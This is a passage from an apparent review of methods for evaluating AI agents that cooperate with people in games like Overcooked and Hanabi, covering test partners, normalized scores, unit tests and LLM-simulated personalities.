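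In three kitchens, people tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, even if that means a somewhat lower score. But after only three rounds of practice, many participants may not have known which settings scored best, and giving each cook one job is a sensible guess. The evidence that people value control is stronger than the evidence that they knowingly accepted a lower score to get it.

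Comparing preferences across studies is difficult because researchers often write their own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires to make comparison easier, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a learned agent. With standard questions, people would still be reporting how cooperative a partner seemed.

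### Which test partners to trust

The choice of test partner can change which agent looks best. In Counter Circuit, the Hidden-Utility agent scored 160 with the human proxy that Biswas and colleagues used, while COLE and Fictitious Co-Play each scored 100. With people, COLE came first and the Hidden-Utility agent came third of four. A researcher who tested only with the proxy would have chosen the wrong agent for these participants. Only the rankings are comparable, because the proxy games may have lasted longer than a minute.

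#### Testing specific situations

An average score is also a poor measure of how an agent handles rare situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program's response to one case at a time. Their tests for Overcooked cover unusual kitchen states, unusual partners, and situations that require memory. For example, such a test could put plates on several counters and check whether the agent still makes soup. The agents that Gessler and colleagues tried could not do this.

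None of the agents passed more than 65% of the tests. Those agents are now old, but the method is still useful because designers can learn from a failed test what to fix. Its weakness is that the tests cover only situations somebody thought of in advance, and a person may do something else.

#### Comparing scores with different partners

A low score may mean that the agent cooperated badly or that its partner was a poor cook. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) addresses this with a set of test partners and a fairer measure. Its partners have built-in preferences, and the researchers select those that call for different responses. The measure divides the team's score by the best score anyone could achieve with that partner:

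S(π, π_p) / S(BR(π_p), π_p),

where BR(π_p) is the best response to partner π_p. An agent that scores 60 with a weak partner whose best possible teammate would reach 80 gets 0.75. If it scores 100 with a strong partner whose best possible teammate would reach 200, it gets only 0.5.

Researchers usually estimate the best response to a partner by training a new agent with that partner alone, but the estimate can be too low because some partners are hard to learn from. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes hand-written, trained and human-based test partners, each with an estimated best score. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat these estimates, so the researchers had to raise them. If the true best score is 80 but the estimate is 50, an agent that scores 60 gets a normalized score of 1.2 instead of 0.75.

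The library's developers also compared the main training methods, giving methods of the same kind equal practice. They tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task, and the choice made a large difference. No method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play, from 2021, was among the three strongest overall, which suggests that some later papers had compared their methods with poorly tuned versions of it.

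COLE was often the weakest method in this comparison, although it had the highest score with people in Counter Circuit. The two results come from different kitchens and versions of the code, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that no single ranking of these methods holds for every kind of partner.

The comparison used only two Overcooked kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The researchers left out Forced Coordination because *ZSC-Eval* had found it did little to distinguish the methods. This was a reasonable way to save computing time, but one cook can make soup alone in both of the remaining kitchens, so a high score there, even relative to the best possible score, does not prove that the agent used its partner's help.

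#### Simulated personalities

Language models can simulate partners who talk and have different temperaments. *CollabBench* (2026) does this in Overcooked and in a game about household tasks. Its simulated players differ in personality traits such as openness. Some are anxious and send many messages, while others avoid communicating. The benchmark measures the score and also has a language model judge how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the tested agent is.

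In Overcooked, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B both scored about 135 when they played as the first cook. DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge, rated GPT-5.2 higher for helpfulness (1.63 against 1.37), a difference the score alone doesn't reveal. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also played the simulated partners and was one of the models under test, so it may favour behaviour like its own. The developers checked that the partners' behaviour varied and looked plausible, but that doesn't establish that people with those personalities would play the same way.

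When the researchers trained a small model only for efficiency in the household game, it completed tasks faster but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. Adding rewards for sending messages and for the judge's ratings prevented this.

Fifteen people then played the household game with the original model, the model trained only for efficiency, and the fully trained model. Both trained models finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained model much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold. But the fully trained model was directly rewarded for friendly communication during its training, so the ratings may partly reflect a more pleasant tone. The study did not measure how often either model used its partner's help.
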